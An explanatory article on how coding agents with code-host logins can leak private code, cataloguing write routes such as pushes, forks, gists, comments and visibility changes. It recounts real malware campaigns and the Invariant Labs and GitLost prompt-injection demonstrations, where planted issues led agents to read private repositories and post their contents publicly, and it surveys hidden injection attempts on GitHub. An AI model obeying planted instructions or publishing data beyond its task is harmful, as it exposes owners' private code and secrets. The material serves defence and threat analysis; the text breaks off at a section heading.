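# How coding agents leak private code through public writes on GitHub and similar hosts

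## What does a coding agent write to a code host, and who can read it?

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to read, write and test software with little supervision. Companies and open-source projects keep their software on a code host, a service such as GitHub or GitLab that stores code and the discussion around it, and many developers now give an agent a login there. An agent with a login (a repository-connected agent, or "agent" for short) can fix a bug, propose the fix to the project and reply to the people who comment on it. It can also use that login to copy a company's private code to a place where anyone on the internet can read it. This takes no special permission, because posting a private file in a comment is the same kind of action as thanking a contributor in one.

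### What a code host stores

The basic unit is the repository, roughly a project's folder. GitHub's *About repositories* explains that a repository holds the project's code and other files, along with each file's revision history. Anyone who makes a full copy also gets every past version, so a password deleted from a file last year is normally still in the history.

A commit is a saved change to one or more files, with a short message describing it. A branch is a parallel version of the code in the same repository, where people can work without changing the main version. Pushing sends commits from one's own machine to the host. A fork is a copy of someone else's repository under one's own account, and it inherits the original's visibility settings.

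Much of what people write on a code host is prose. An issue is a suggestion, task or question about a repository, and on GitHub anyone can open one in a public repository. A pull request is a proposal to merge the changes on one branch into another, and the repository's collaborators accept or reject it. Issues and pull requests each have a discussion thread made up of comments, and a comment on a pull request can be attached to a specific line of code. GitLab has much the same objects but calls a pull request a "merge request".

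A gist is a shareable file that doesn't belong to any project. Gists can be public or "secret". GitHub's *Creating gists* warns that secret gists "aren't private" because anyone who has or discovers the address can open them, even though search does not list them. When GitHub (2025) began reporting credentials found in secret gists to the companies that had issued them, it called the belief that these gists are private a common misconception.

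Who can read a repository depends on its visibility setting and on where it is hosted. Anyone on the internet can read a public repository, even without an account. Only the owner and the people the owner has shared it with can read a private one, except that if an organisation owns it, certain members can too, always including the organisation's owners. Large customers also have a level in between. The edition of GitHub's *About repositories* for companies that run their own copy of the host describes "internal" repositories, which every member of the enterprise can read, even people in organisations with no part in the project. Outside collaborators, such as a contractor with access to a single repository, cannot. If a company runs its own copy behind a firewall, "public" means everyone who uses that copy.

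### How an agent connects

A coding agent works in a loop. The model receives a task and some text, then outputs a request for an action, such as opening a file, running the tests or posting a comment. A surrounding program carries out the action and returns the result as more text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Developers usually connect this loop to a code host in one of three ways.

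The simplest setup is to run the agent on the developer's own machine. The agent edits files there directly and pushes or comments with the developer's login, so the host attributes those actions to the developer. The agent can also read whatever else that login gives access to.

A hosted agent runs on the vendor's machines. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent works on each task in a temporary environment and, according to GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent*, creates the branch, writes the commit messages and pushes without the developer's help. When somebody assigns it an issue, according to Microsoft's training unit *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the agent adds an emoji reaction to the issue, creates a branch, opens a draft pull request, pushes commits and keeps updating the pull request's description with status messages. Anyone who can read the repository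 can see all of this, and most of it appears before a person has looked at the code. By default, Copilot can read only the repository where the task started. Its settings can let it read others, but it cannot change them.

Anthropic's hosted sessions also copy code from GitHub and push branches. Anthropic's *Claude Code on the web* explains that, on the company's own infrastructure, the GitHub credential never enters the session's machine, and a separate server attaches it to each request. The agent therefore cannot publish the credential, but it can still push code with it.

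Then there are agents inside automated workflows. Code hosts have long run scripts when something happens in a repository, for example tests whenever someone pushes a commit, and GitHub's service for this is called GitHub Actions. An agent can be one step in such a script. Anthropic's *GitHub Actions* gives the example of a daily job that summarises the previous day's commits and the open issues, and of an agent that starts when somebody mentions it in a comment. A new issue or pull request can start one as well. Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026), in *GitInject*, searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that refer to Anthropic's agent, 2,200 that refer to OpenAI's and 1,600 that refer to Google's. These are counts of files, some of which may be copies or out of use, but they show that the practice is common. In the setups that Isbarov and colleagues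 studied, an outsider's contribution starts the agent and no maintainer approves the run first, so the person who sets the agent going may be a stranger to the project. (The line between hosted agents and workflow agents is blurry. Copilot cloud agent runs on GitHub Actions too, and its users can set it to start when somebody opens an issue.)

In each arrangement the agent acts through a token, a credential used in place of a password. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, a token can do whatever its owner can do, except what the owner withheld when granting it. Some kinds of token let the owner restrict access more finely than others. The wording of the task doesn't change what the token can do. If a developer asks for a spelling correction in one repository and the token covers forty, the agent can read all forty. The repositories an agent can read are its read scope,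 and those it can write to are its write scope.

### Reader sets and leaks

The reader set of an object is everyone who can read it, whether or not they ever have. An object can be a repository, an issue thread, a comment, a gist or anything else on the host. Anyone with the address of a secret gist can open it, for example, so it is safest to treat its reader set as the whole internet.

Information leaks when it flows from an object A to an object B that has at least one reader who cannot read A, that is, when B's set of readers, R(B), is not a subset of A's, R(A).

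Suppose a company has a private repository for its payment system, which 12 people can read, and also maintains a public software library. A user of the library opens an issue about a crash, and a developer asks an agent to answer. The agent traces the crash to the way the payment system calls the library, and it pastes twenty lines of the payment code into the public thread as an explanation. R(A) is 12 people and R(B) is everyone on the internet, so this is a leak. If the agent instead posted the same twenty lines as a comment on a pull request inside the payment repository, nothing would leak, because the comment would have the same 12 readers as the code. The text is identical in both cases, so nobody could tell whether it was a leak by reading the comment alone.

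A copy can be a leak even if it has fewer readers than the original. If the agent copies the payment code into another private repository with five readers, and one of them is a contractor who is not among the 12, that is a small leak. The leaked information doesn't have to be code. It can be a paraphrase, a description of an unfixed bug, or a name. Willison's *GitHub MCP Exploited* describes a 2025 attack through GitHub's own connector for agents, in which the public pull request revealed the names of private repositories. A repository's readers can also change. If an administrator makes a repository public years after an agent copied private information into it, the leak happens on that day, even if no agent is running.

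The definition of a leak does not depend on intent, so a company that deliberately moves a module from a private repository to a public one has leaked it. This makes the definition easy to check mechanically, but it does not distinguish the flows an owner wants from the ones an owner would want to prevent. Exfiltration is the narrower term for a leak that somebody causes on purpose. A public write is any action on a code host whose result people outside the owning organisation can read. Most public writes leak nothing. A leak can also happen without a public write, for example when code is copied from a private repository into an internal one.

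### Prompt injection and the three conditions for theft

Nobody meant any harm in the payment example, but an outsider can try to produce the same result deliberately. The developer's request, the files and the strangers' comments all reach the model as one long sequence of text, and models cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves by its source, according to *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025). Prompt injection exploits this weakness by getting an agent to follow instructions in text that it reads as data. Simon Willison, a software developer, coined the term after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also passes off data as commands. He distinguishes prompt injection, where the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, where the user talks a model into doing something its maker forbids.

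Code hosts expose agents to a lot of untrusted text. On a public repository, nearly anyone can open an issue, post a comment or submit a pull request, and an attacker needs only one of these abilities. They don't need access to the private code or membership of the project. Isbarov and colleagues distinguish the operator's instructions (the workflow's configuration and prompts) from everything that outsiders contribute. An injection succeeds when the agent acts on the outsiders' text as if it were the operator's.

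Models have become harder to fool since Willison wrote in 2025 that such an attack had a "very good chance" of working. Isbarov and colleagues say that leading models increasingly resist instructions in the body of an issue or pull request, although at least one serious attack still worked against the agents of each of the four providers they tested. Anthropic reported in the summer of 2026 that none of 720 injection attempts had succeeded against three of its models in Claude Code's "auto mode", a setting in which automatic checks replace most requests for the developer's approval. An outside firm ran the test for Anthropic, and Willison wanted more independent confirmation before believing the problem solved. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would rule out a true success rate above roughly 0.4 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. But the attempts came from only 72 scenarios,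 so the evidence is weaker than that, and a real attacker can keep inventing new scenarios.

Stealing data through an agent takes more than a successful injection. Willison names three conditions that together make it possible: the agent has access to private data, reads content that an attacker can write, and can send data out. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The agent in the payment example meets all three conditions because it can read the private repository, reads a public thread where strangers post, and can reply in that thread.

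An agent's reply on the code host is a less obvious exit for private data. Willison's general list of exits is mostly web traffic: a request to an attacker's server, an image that loads from one, or a link for the user to click. But he also counts a pull request as an exit when he discusses GitHub's connector, and GitHub now takes the same view. The home page of Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents inside GitHub Actions, lists "writes" alongside web pages and APIs as forms of outbound access. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), which describes the system's security design, includes in its threat model a prompt-injected agent that hides stolen credentials in issues, pull requests or comments. A firewall that blocks every address except the code host's therefore leaves this exit open. The attacker doesn't need a server to receive the data, because the code host will show it to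 any visitor.

### Three causes of a leak

A leak can also start without an attacker's text. An agent may publish something without being asked because a public write looked like a step towards finishing the task. For example, it might upload a log to a gist so that a reviewer can see it. GitHub's engineers plan for agents that are "buggy or prompt-injected" and warn that agents pursue their tasks "by any means". This is a design assumption, not a measure of how often such leaks happen. The remaining cause is a developer's careless instruction. For example, a developer tells the agent to report a bug to a public project with everything needed to reproduce it, and the agent includes private code in the report.

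Willison similarly distinguishes accidental damage by agents from prompt injection, and he worries more about injection. But his examples of accidents are deleted files and a wiped database, and unlike those losses, disclosure can't be undone with a backup.

Different causes need different defences. Theft by injection needs all three of Willison's conditions, but a leak caused by the agent's own choice or a careless instruction needs only private data and a way to send it out. Shielding the agent from strangers' text, or training the model to ignore it, therefore doesn't address those two causes. Anthropic's result of zero out of 720, even taken at face value, covers only attackers. Limits on what an agent can read or where it can write apply to all three causes. In practice, the causes can also combine. An instruction as loose as "deal with the open issues" is careless on the developer's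 part, and it also leads the agent to read strangers' text.

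## Which ordinary write actions can publish private code?

Around ten ordinary actions on a code host can publish private code. In some, the agent creates a repository or gist and puts the code there. Others, such as pushing a branch or posting a comment, use a repository where the agent already works. The difference matters for defence because an organisation may never need an agent to create repositories, but an agent that can't push or comment is not much use. An agent can also make a private repository public, which exposes the existing code without copying it or creating anything new.

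The permissions on a token follow this division only roughly. GitHub's newer "fine-grained" tokens have one permission for code and releases, others for issues and pull requests, and an "administration" permission for creating repositories and changing their settings. Gists have a separate permission that belongs to the person's account, not to a repository. On the older "classic" tokens, a single permission called "repo" lets the holder push code, comment, create a repository and make a private one public, though deleting one takes an extra permission. GitHub's command-line program, which many local agents use, requests both "repo" and gist access when the developer logs in. An agent in a GitHub Actions workflow normally gets a token for that one repository, so it can't create repositories or gists unless somebody gives it a broader token.

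### Pushing a branch

An agent with write access to a public repository can publish private code by committing it and pushing the commit to a branch. Anyone can read the branch as soon as the push finishes, even if nobody opens a pull request. If the organisation owns the repository, its staff can find the branch in the branch list, but it looks like any other branch.

Someone without write access can push to a fork instead. GitHub's *Forks* explains that anyone can fork a public repository to a personal account, that the fork is also public, and that its owner can't make it private separately from the original. Saving unfinished work to a fork of a public project therefore publishes it. The fork's owner controls it, and the employer may not know it exists. Because a repository and its forks share stored Git data, a commit that an employee's agent pushes to a personal fork can also be reachable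 through the company's own repository. The security company Truffle Security has shown that deleting a repository doesn't reliably remove its commits.

A push also carries commit messages and a branch name, either of which can reveal a customer's identity or an unfixed bug. Commit messages are easy to find through search. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research group, found that malware in April 2026 used GitHub's public commit search to collect stolen tokens it had left in commit messages.

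### Private copies of public projects

Many companies keep a private copy of an open-source project that they use and improve. According to a feature request on GitLab, they do this because they often want to review a change internally before offering it to the public project, called the upstream or parent. A company then opens one merge request in the private copy and a second, public one to the parent. Code leaks if the company opens the public request too early or includes more than the reviewers approved.

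On GitHub, a company can't keep its private copy of a public project as an ordinary fork, because a repository and all its forks have the same visibility. When a company makes a private project public, GitHub disconnects the project's private forks and keeps them private. (The exception is that maintainers fixing a vulnerability can open a temporary private fork from a security advisory.) The company therefore has to copy the code into a separate repository. GitHub doesn't accept pull requests between unconnected repositories, so an agent that wants to contribute a change must first push it to the public parent or to a public fork. That push publishes the private code, and the pull request then draws the maintainers' attention to it.

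A push can publish much more than the intended change, because Git sends every commit in the branch's history that the destination doesn't have yet. Suppose a company has made 300 private commits to its copy of a public project, and an agent adds a one-line fix on top and pushes that branch to the public fork. The push publishes all 301 commits. To send only the fix, the agent has to start a new branch from the public version and apply the fix there.

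GitLab allows private forks of public projects, so a single merge request can take commits straight from a private project to a public one. GitLab lists 12,704 forks of its own main project, and 1,777 of them, about one in seven, are private. According to GitLab's *Forks*, the person who creates a fork chooses its visibility. A change described in GitLab's *Stop unlinking the fork when changing visibility* stops users from making a fork more public than its parent. If the parent later becomes more restricted, an existing fork keeps its old visibility, so it can still end up visible to more people than its parent.

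GitLab's *Merge requests for confidential issues* warns that a merge request in a public repository is public even if the issue it fixes is confidential. It recommends that developers work in a private fork and open a merge request to the parent repository only when they are ready to make the commits public. The commits become readable when the developer opens the request, even if a maintainer never accepts it.

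GitLab has had some safeguards against accidentally exposing private code through a merge request from a fork. According to GitLab's documentation for version 17.6, these requests go to the parent project by default. But an edition of GitLab's help pages says that if the fork is more private than its parent, the request stays inside the fork by default to avoid exposing private code. The current *Forks* page doesn't mention this exception, and a default wouldn't stop an agent that names the public parent as its target. GitLab's website also shows a warning in some cases. shells3c (2023) reported in *No security warning when you submit MR* that the warning did not appear if the fork's project was public and only its code was restricted to members. An agent that opens merge requests through GitLab's API would not get a warning shown on the website.

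### New repositories and gists

An agent can create a public repository with one request and then push private code into it. The code is public once the push finishes. Any GitHub user can create a public repository in a personal account, but creating one inside an organisation requires the organisation's permission. The organisation's audit log records repositories created inside it, but those created in a developer's personal account appear in the developer's own security log, which the employer doesn't normally see.

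A gist takes even less work, since a single request can contain both the file's name and its text. Leon (2024) points out in *Do Secrets Leak on Public GitHub Gists in 2024?* that GitHub makes gists secret by default. Anyone with the address can still open a secret gist, and because every gist is a Git repository, they can also copy its whole history. An agent usually creates a gist to show it to someone, and if the agent links to the gist in a public pull request, everyone who reads the pull request can open it. The owner can later make a secret gist public but cannot make a public gist secret.

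Gists belong to individual users, not organisations, so the company that owns the code usually has no record of them. GitHub's scan of secret gists looks only for credentials, so it doesn't report private code that contains none. Leon traces a 2014 breach at Uber to a cloud access key that someone had posted in a public gist. Unlike a gist, GitLab's equivalent, the snippet, can be made private.

### Making a private repository public

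Making a private repository public is the most drastic route, because it publishes the whole repository at once. According to GitHub's *About repository visibility*, changing who can read a repository requires admin permission on it. An organisation can allow only its owners to make the change.

GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* lists the consequences of making a private repository public. Anyone can read and fork the code. The history and logs of the repository's automated workflows also become public, and these can reveal the names of the organisation's other repositories that supplied a workflow. GitHub disables the repository's push rulesets, which restrict what people may push, and erases its list of watchers, so colleagues who were watching it may stop getting notifications once the code is public.

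To make a private repository public on GitHub's website, a user has to find the setting in the "Danger Zone" section of the page and confirm the choice more than once. A program can make the same change with one request and no confirmation screens. The organisation's audit log records the change, and GitHub also publishes it as account activity.

### Comments, releases and images

A comment is probably the easiest way to leak a short piece of code. On most public repositories, anyone with a GitHub account can post one, and it is public immediately. The same is true of pull request descriptions. Review comments, which are attached to lines of code, can stay in draft until the reviewer submits the review. An agent may quote private code in any of these to explain a bug or justify a change. In the organisation's own repository, people following the thread get a notification. If the agent comments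 on somebody else's project, for example to ask about an error in a library, the organisation may have no record of it.

Unlike GitHub, GitLab lets members mark an issue in a public project as confidential. Two issues in the same project can have different readers, so an agent can't rely on the project's visibility alone to judge who will read its comment.

A release is a packaged version of the software, often with files attached for users to download. Publishing one requires write access. Only people with write access can see a draft release, but once it is published in a public repository, its files are public. An agent that builds a release on a developer's machine can accidentally include a configuration file or a log.

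Images can also leak code, since a screenshot of an editor shows whatever file is open. GitHub uploads an image as soon as someone drops it into a comment box, before the comment is posted. In a public repository, anyone with the image's address can open it without logging in. Agents have also created public repositories just to host screenshots, although attaching an image to a comment doesn't require a new repository.

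The rules on GitHub compare as follows. "Everyone" means everyone on the internet.

| Action | New object? | Permission needed | Who can read it, and from when | What the organisation that owns the code can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a branch, with its name and commit messages | No, unless the agent creates a fork first | Write access to the public repository or fork | Everyone, once the push finishes | The branch, if it is in the organisation's repository; often nothing in a personal fork |
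| Pull request from a private copy to a public parent | No, if the public fork exists | Write access to the parent or a fork, then an account that can open the request | Everyone, from the push on GitHub; from the opening of the request on GitLab | The request in the parent's public list |
| Create a public repository | Yes | Right to create repositories in the account or organisation | Everyone, once the code is in it | An audit log entry if it is in the organisation; usually nothing if it is in a personal account |
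| Create a gist | Yes | Gist access on a personal account | Everyone if public; anyone with the address if secret; both from creation | Usually nothing |
| Make a private repository public | No | Admin permission, or ownership of the organisation if it restricts the change | Everyone, immediately, including past versions and workflow logs | An audit log entry |
| Issue comment, pull request description or review comment | No | Usually any account | Everyone, from posting or from submission of the review | A notification in its own repositories; often nothing elsewhere |
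| Release file | No | Write access | Everyone, from publication | The release page, if it owns the repository |
| Image attached to a comment | No | Same as for a comment | Anyone with the address, from upload | The thread, if someone posts the comment |

### s1ngularity and Shai-Hulud

Attackers have used two of these routes on a large scale, running malware that used stolen logins to create public repositories and make private ones public. These attacks show that GitHub accepts both actions in bulk from ordinary tokens. They aren't evidence of how often coding agents leak code, because nobody tricked an agent into publishing anything.

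The first attack, s1ngularity, began on 26 August 2025 with Nx, a software build tool that people install about six million times a week. Strumpflohner, writing for the Nx team in *S1ngularity*, explains that the attackers exploited a flaw in one of the project's GitHub workflows, stole the token used to publish Nx, and released infected versions. These stayed available for four hours. On Linux and macOS machines that installed one of them, the malware collected credentials and files and, where it could, uploaded them to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account.

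Wiz, a cloud security company that helped victims respond, counts over 1,700 users whose secrets became public this way in *s1ngularity's Aftermath*. More people may have run the malware without any upload, because it published data only if it found GitHub's command-line program and could create a repository. GitHub disabled the new repositories the next morning, after about eight hours according to Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), which was long enough for the attacker and others to download the contents. Almost 90 per cent of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day later.

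An attacker then used those tokens to make private repositories public. This exposed over 6,700 repositories from at least 480 accounts, two thirds of them organisations. One organisation had more than 700 exposed. Wiz had earlier counted over 5,500 repositories made public in roughly ten hours, apparently by a single script working through them one at a time. In a third phase, two compromised accounts uploaded over 500 repositories belonging to one organisation.

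In the first phase, the malware looked for command-line AI agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon on the victim's machine and prompted them to search for interesting files. About half of the victims had at least one of these agents installed. The agents often refused, failed to run or searched the wrong folder, and Wiz estimates that they contributed to a successful theft in under a quarter of cases. They were used only to find files, while an ordinary script created the repositories and uploaded the data.

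Wiz thinks the attacker published the stolen data on GitHub to avoid running a server that investigators could trace. Publishing there also made the theft hard for employers to notice, because many of the new repositories were in personal accounts, which the employers' logs did not cover. The security advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), told users to look for the repository in their own account's log. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organisations hit by the attack, and the vast majority said they had not known about it.

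Three weeks later, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, by infecting any package it could reach with the publishing tokens it found. It also created public repositories for stolen credentials and copied organisations' private repositories into public ones in personal accounts. According to Wiz's *Shai-Hulud* (2025), the worm created each copy as a private repository and immediately made it public, so a rule that only forbids creating public repositories would not prevent this.

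The numbers were smaller this time. Wiz initially found 36 users with exposed credentials and 8 whose private repositories had become public. UpGuard's *Identifying Companies Affected by the Shai-Hulud NPM Supply Chain Attack* (2025) found 207 affected repositories belonging to 37 users, using GitHub's public record of events, which lists new public repositories and changes from private to public. Of the repositories, 175 had the description the worm gave to formerly private ones. One user had 50 exposed repositories with their employer's name on them. Anyone could watch the same record in real time, so a stranger could learn of a leak before the employer did.

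A second version in November 2025 was much larger. GitGuardian, a company that searches for leaked credentials, counted 20,649 public repositories in a snapshot from 24 November, and Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) later reported over 30,000. These repositories held stolen credentials and system data. Many were duplicates from build machines that ran the malware repeatedly, so there were fewer victims than repositories. If the malware found no GitHub login on a machine, it published the data through an earlier victim's account, so a company could search all its employees' accounts and still miss its own data.

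Attackers were still creating public repositories with stolen logins in 2026. Unit 42 describes new variants in April, May and June. One of the May attacks sent the data to a public repository in the victim's account if the attacker's own server didn't receive it.

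## How can a stranger's issue make an agent publish a private repository?

If an agent can read private repositories and post in public ones, a stranger may be able to make it publish private files just by opening an issue. Two security companies have demonstrated this with GitHub's own tools, one in May 2025 and the other in July 2026. Both attacked repositories they had set up for the purpose, so no company lost any code.

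### Invariant Labs and the Pac-Man repository

Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, developed the 2025 attack that Willison wrote about. It used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting a model to outside tools. The server gives the model a list of actions on GitHub, such as reading an issue or opening a pull request, and uses the owner's token to carry out the ones the model requests.

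Milanta and Beurer-Kellner used a demonstration account with a public repository for a Pac-Man game and several private repositories containing personal projects and details of the owner's life. Acting as the attacker, they opened an issue in the public repository, which anyone with a GitHub account can do. The issue looked like a suggestion for the project's documentation, but following it meant collecting information about the owner from the account's other repositories.

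Acting as the owner, they then asked Claude 4 Opus, at the time a very recent Anthropic model, to look at the open issues. This required permission to read the public repository's issues. The agent worked through the list until it reached the planted issue, then began reading the owner's private repositories, which the request hadn't called for. It could do this because its GitHub connection covered them as well as the public repository.

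Finally, the agent put what it had found into a pull request in the Pac-Man repository. This step required write access to that repository's code and pull requests. Anyone could read the pull request, which revealed the name of a private project and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America.

The owner had a chance to stop this, because the agent ran in Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, which by default asks the user to approve each action. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner say that many users choose "Always Allow" instead and stop watching, though they give no figure. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that approval only protects users who check the details of every action, which becomes a burden when the agent takes many actions.

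Milanta and Beurer-Kellner describe the injection as fairly simple, and they chose a model with thorough safety training to show that such training isn't enough. But they report one successful run against one model and don't say how many attempts they made. Anthropic has since released several newer models, so the result doesn't show how well the same issue would work today.

### GitLost

In the second demonstration, nobody had to ask the agent for anything. *GitLost* (2026), by Sasi Levi of Noma Security, reports an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows, the system for running agents inside GitHub Actions. A team describes the agent's job in plain language in a text file, which GitHub's software turns into an automated workflow. The agent can be Claude or GitHub's Copilot, and Levi's test used Copilot, according to Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking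 a Private Repo* (2026).

The workflow started whenever a person or program assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text and could reply with a comment. It could also read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

Levi's team opened an issue in the organisation's public repository, which any account can do. The issue looked like a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer. An automation then assigned the issue, which started the agent. Outsiders can't normally assign issues on GitHub, so an attacker using this trigger depends on the organisation's staff or software to do it. Levi reports that the attack also worked with other triggers.

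The agent followed the instructions in the issue and fetched the README file, a project's introductory page, from two repositories, one public and one private. It could fetch the private one because the workflow had read access to the rest of the organisation. The agent also had permission to request comments. It requested one containing the contents of both files, and a separate job posted it in the public thread. A safeguard against this kind of disclosure was in place but failed.

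Levi's demonstration leaked one private README from a test repository, though some headlines said that GitHub's agent had leaked "private repositories". The workflow could presumably have read more valuable files in the same way, but Levi didn't demonstrate this. Levi tried multiple variations before one worked and doesn't say how many failed, so readers can't calculate a success rate. The issue and the record of the workflow's run are public, so other people can check that the leak happened.

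| | Invariant Labs, 2025 | GitLost, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What started the agent | The owner's request to look at the open issues | An automation that assigned the issue |
| Read scope | The owner's public and private repositories | The issue's repository and others in the organisation, including private ones |
| Write scope used | Code and pull requests in the public repository | Comments on the issue |
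| Route | A public pull request | A public comment |
| Was a person present? | Yes, and able to refuse each action unless "Always Allow" was on | Nobody had to be |

### Permissions that somebody had granted

In both attacks, the agent's token allowed every read and write the agent requested, so GitHub carried them out. Neither attack needed a stolen password or a bug in GitHub's software. Security engineers call a program a "confused deputy" when it uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Here, the stranger couldn't open the private repository but could write text that an agent with access to it would read.

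GitHub's usual access controls don't stop this attack because they check whose token the agent is using, not whose instructions it is following. In the Pac-Man case, a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. The agent might still have followed the planted issue, but it couldn't have read any private repositories.

### A vulnerability, a design fault or a bad configuration?

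Levi calls GitLost a "critical" vulnerability, as does much of the trade press, including SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection* and SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026). The word fits the outcome, since an outsider with no rights obtained private data despite the product's safeguard against it.

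Unlike most vulnerabilities, this one had no code fix, according to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*. Noma suggested that GitHub's documentation warn teams about sharing credentials between repositories. Soon after the disclosure, The Next Web reported that GitHub had not added the warning or answered questions from The Register, another news site.

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner also call their finding a "vulnerability", but they say the code of GitHub's MCP server is not at fault and GitHub alone can't patch the problem. They consider the fault architectural, because the agent reads outsiders' text and acts with the owner's authority, whichever model is connected to the server. DevClass similarly described everything in the attack as "working as designed".

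InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a Hacker News commenter who explains why the fix for SQL injection doesn't work for agents. Programmers fixed SQL injection by keeping the user's data separate from the commands, but an agent's input is supposed to influence what it does. An agent that ignored what people asked for in issues would be useless for answering them. GitHub had conceded part of this four months before GitLost, when its engineers wrote that agents in automated workflows "must consume untrusted inputs".

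The third view is that the people who set up the agent gave it too much access. Expert Insights blames GitLost on a workflow with excessive permissions and a safeguard that an attacker could bypass. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* supports this view. It says that the agent's reading tools cover only the current repository and public ones by default. The workflow's owner has to configure additional authentication, such as a personal access token that covers other private repositories, before the tools can read them. Somebody at Noma must therefore have given the test workflow a credential for the private repository. A workflow's owner can also restrict the tools to the current repository with a single setting.

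GitHub has another control that limits whose text the agent sees. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a scale of trust, from code that maintainers have merged down to posts by blocked users. If a team sets the threshold at "approved", the agent sees content from the project's owners, members and collaborators but not from strangers. Somebody proposed a similar filter for the MCP server in 2025, and DevClass called it crude because it would remove many useful contributions. Some jobs can't be done with such a filter. For example, an agent that looks for spam, a use GitHub lists in its documentation, has to read what strangers post.

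Misconfiguration explains GitLost better than it explains the Pac-Man attack. In GitLost, someone had to add read access across private repositories to the workflow. In the Pac-Man attack, the owner had only connected an agent to their own account, which is an ordinary way to use an MCP server. Calling that a misconfiguration seems harsh, although a narrower token would have been safer.

GitHub can't make a model reliably ignore instructions in an issue, as the architectural explanation holds, but it can set narrow defaults and filter content by author. Invariant and Noma benefit commercially if customers believe that the host can't solve the problem. Invariant recommends its own products as the remedy, including one that can enforce a rule of one repository per session, and Noma also sells protection for agents. Their commercial interest is a reason to be careful with words like "critical",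 but not to doubt the leaks themselves, which both companies documented in detail.

The label matters mainly because it affects who has to act. A company that sees GitLost as GitHub's bug may wait for a patch when it would do better to check what its agents can read. Removing access to private repositories would have stopped both attacks, however the model behaved. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted by InfoQ, advises companies to treat any private repository that an agent can read as "one well-crafted issue away from public". That is a sensible rule for granting access, but it probably overstates how easily an issue can manipulate current models.

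### How often strangers try it

The two attacks were staged, but Microsoft (2026) says it saw real injection attempts in public repositories, aimed at workflows that used agents from several vendors. In one attempt, the instructions were in an HTML comment, which GitHub doesn't display on the page but a model receives if it reads the raw file.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) measured how often people leave hidden text of this kind for agents. The study covered every public issue and pull request created on GitHub from June to September 2026, about 95 million. It also included roughly 48 million older items and comments from a public archive, and the README files of the two million most popular repositories.

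A program first found 4.9 million issues, pull requests and comments containing text that GitHub hides from human readers. Most of this text had nothing to do with AI. Two language models then searched for text addressed to an agent and kept 13,141 items. In 60 per cent of those, all the hidden text came from the project's own template, which GitHub copies into each new issue or pull request. Nakibly and Babo removed these items and reviewed the remaining 5,251 by hand. They found instructions or messages for agents in 2,281 of them, across 435 repositories.

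| Purpose of the hidden text | Items | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent claims a task so that others skip it |
| Steering what an agent writes | 374 | 16% | A request for code reviews in Japanese |
| Restricting or identifying agents | 345 | 15% | A notice telling agents not to fill in the part meant for humans |
| Attacking someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | An attempt to obtain the agent's credentials |

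About one item in 3.3 million contained a hidden attack, and the README files added four more attacks. The second model had labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but manual review confirmed only 32 of those labels. A keyword search did no better, because most of its matches came from people discussing prompt injection. Automated counts without a manual check could therefore exaggerate the problem many times over.

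Nakibly and Babo both work for Radware, which also sells security products. Their main finding is that attacks are rare, which is not the result a security vendor would prefer. They have published every item they counted.

The count leaves out visible instructions, which is a serious gap for this question because both demonstrations seem to have used visible text disguised as an ordinary request. The true number of attacks is therefore higher than 43, by an unknown amount. Some of the 43, however, may be the work of researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use to prove that an attack works. Nakibly and Babo counted these six because a real attacker could use the same services.

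The average is also a poor guide to the risk to any one project. Nineteen of the 43 attacks targeted repositories belonging to six technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than half addressed a particular agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues, and nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields. Those attackers must have read the project's workflow files first.

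Their goals were mostly different from those in the two demonstrations. Nineteen attacks were attempts to steal secrets, such as tokens, from the agent's environment. Sixteen were attempts to use the agent for some other task, including eleven from one account whose owner wanted agents to star and follow its repositories. The other eight were attempts to falsify the agent's decision about an issue or pull request. Nakibly and Babo do not describe copying a private repository into a public thread as a goal, although a thief could use a stolen token to access private code.

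They also tested all 43 attacks on five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, using imitation tools that recorded each requested action without carrying it out. Four of the models never requested the action the attacker wanted. The fifth, a small and fast OpenAI model, did so in eight attacks, or 19 per cent. Each model had only one turn per attack, and the setup only approximated the real projects' workflows, so these figures don't predict success rates in practice. The small model's failures still matter because companies tend to choose cheap, fast models for agents that run on every new issue.

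When Nakibly and Babo checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online and unchanged. Only one of the targeted projects had removed the attack. Some maintainers had closed the issue, but agents can still read the text of a closed issue.

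## Can an agent leak when it works in only one repository?

An agent that can read only one public repository can still leak credentials, because the machine it runs on usually holds some that the repository's readers can't see. If the agent copies one into a comment in the same repository, anyone on the internet can read it.

### What the machine holds

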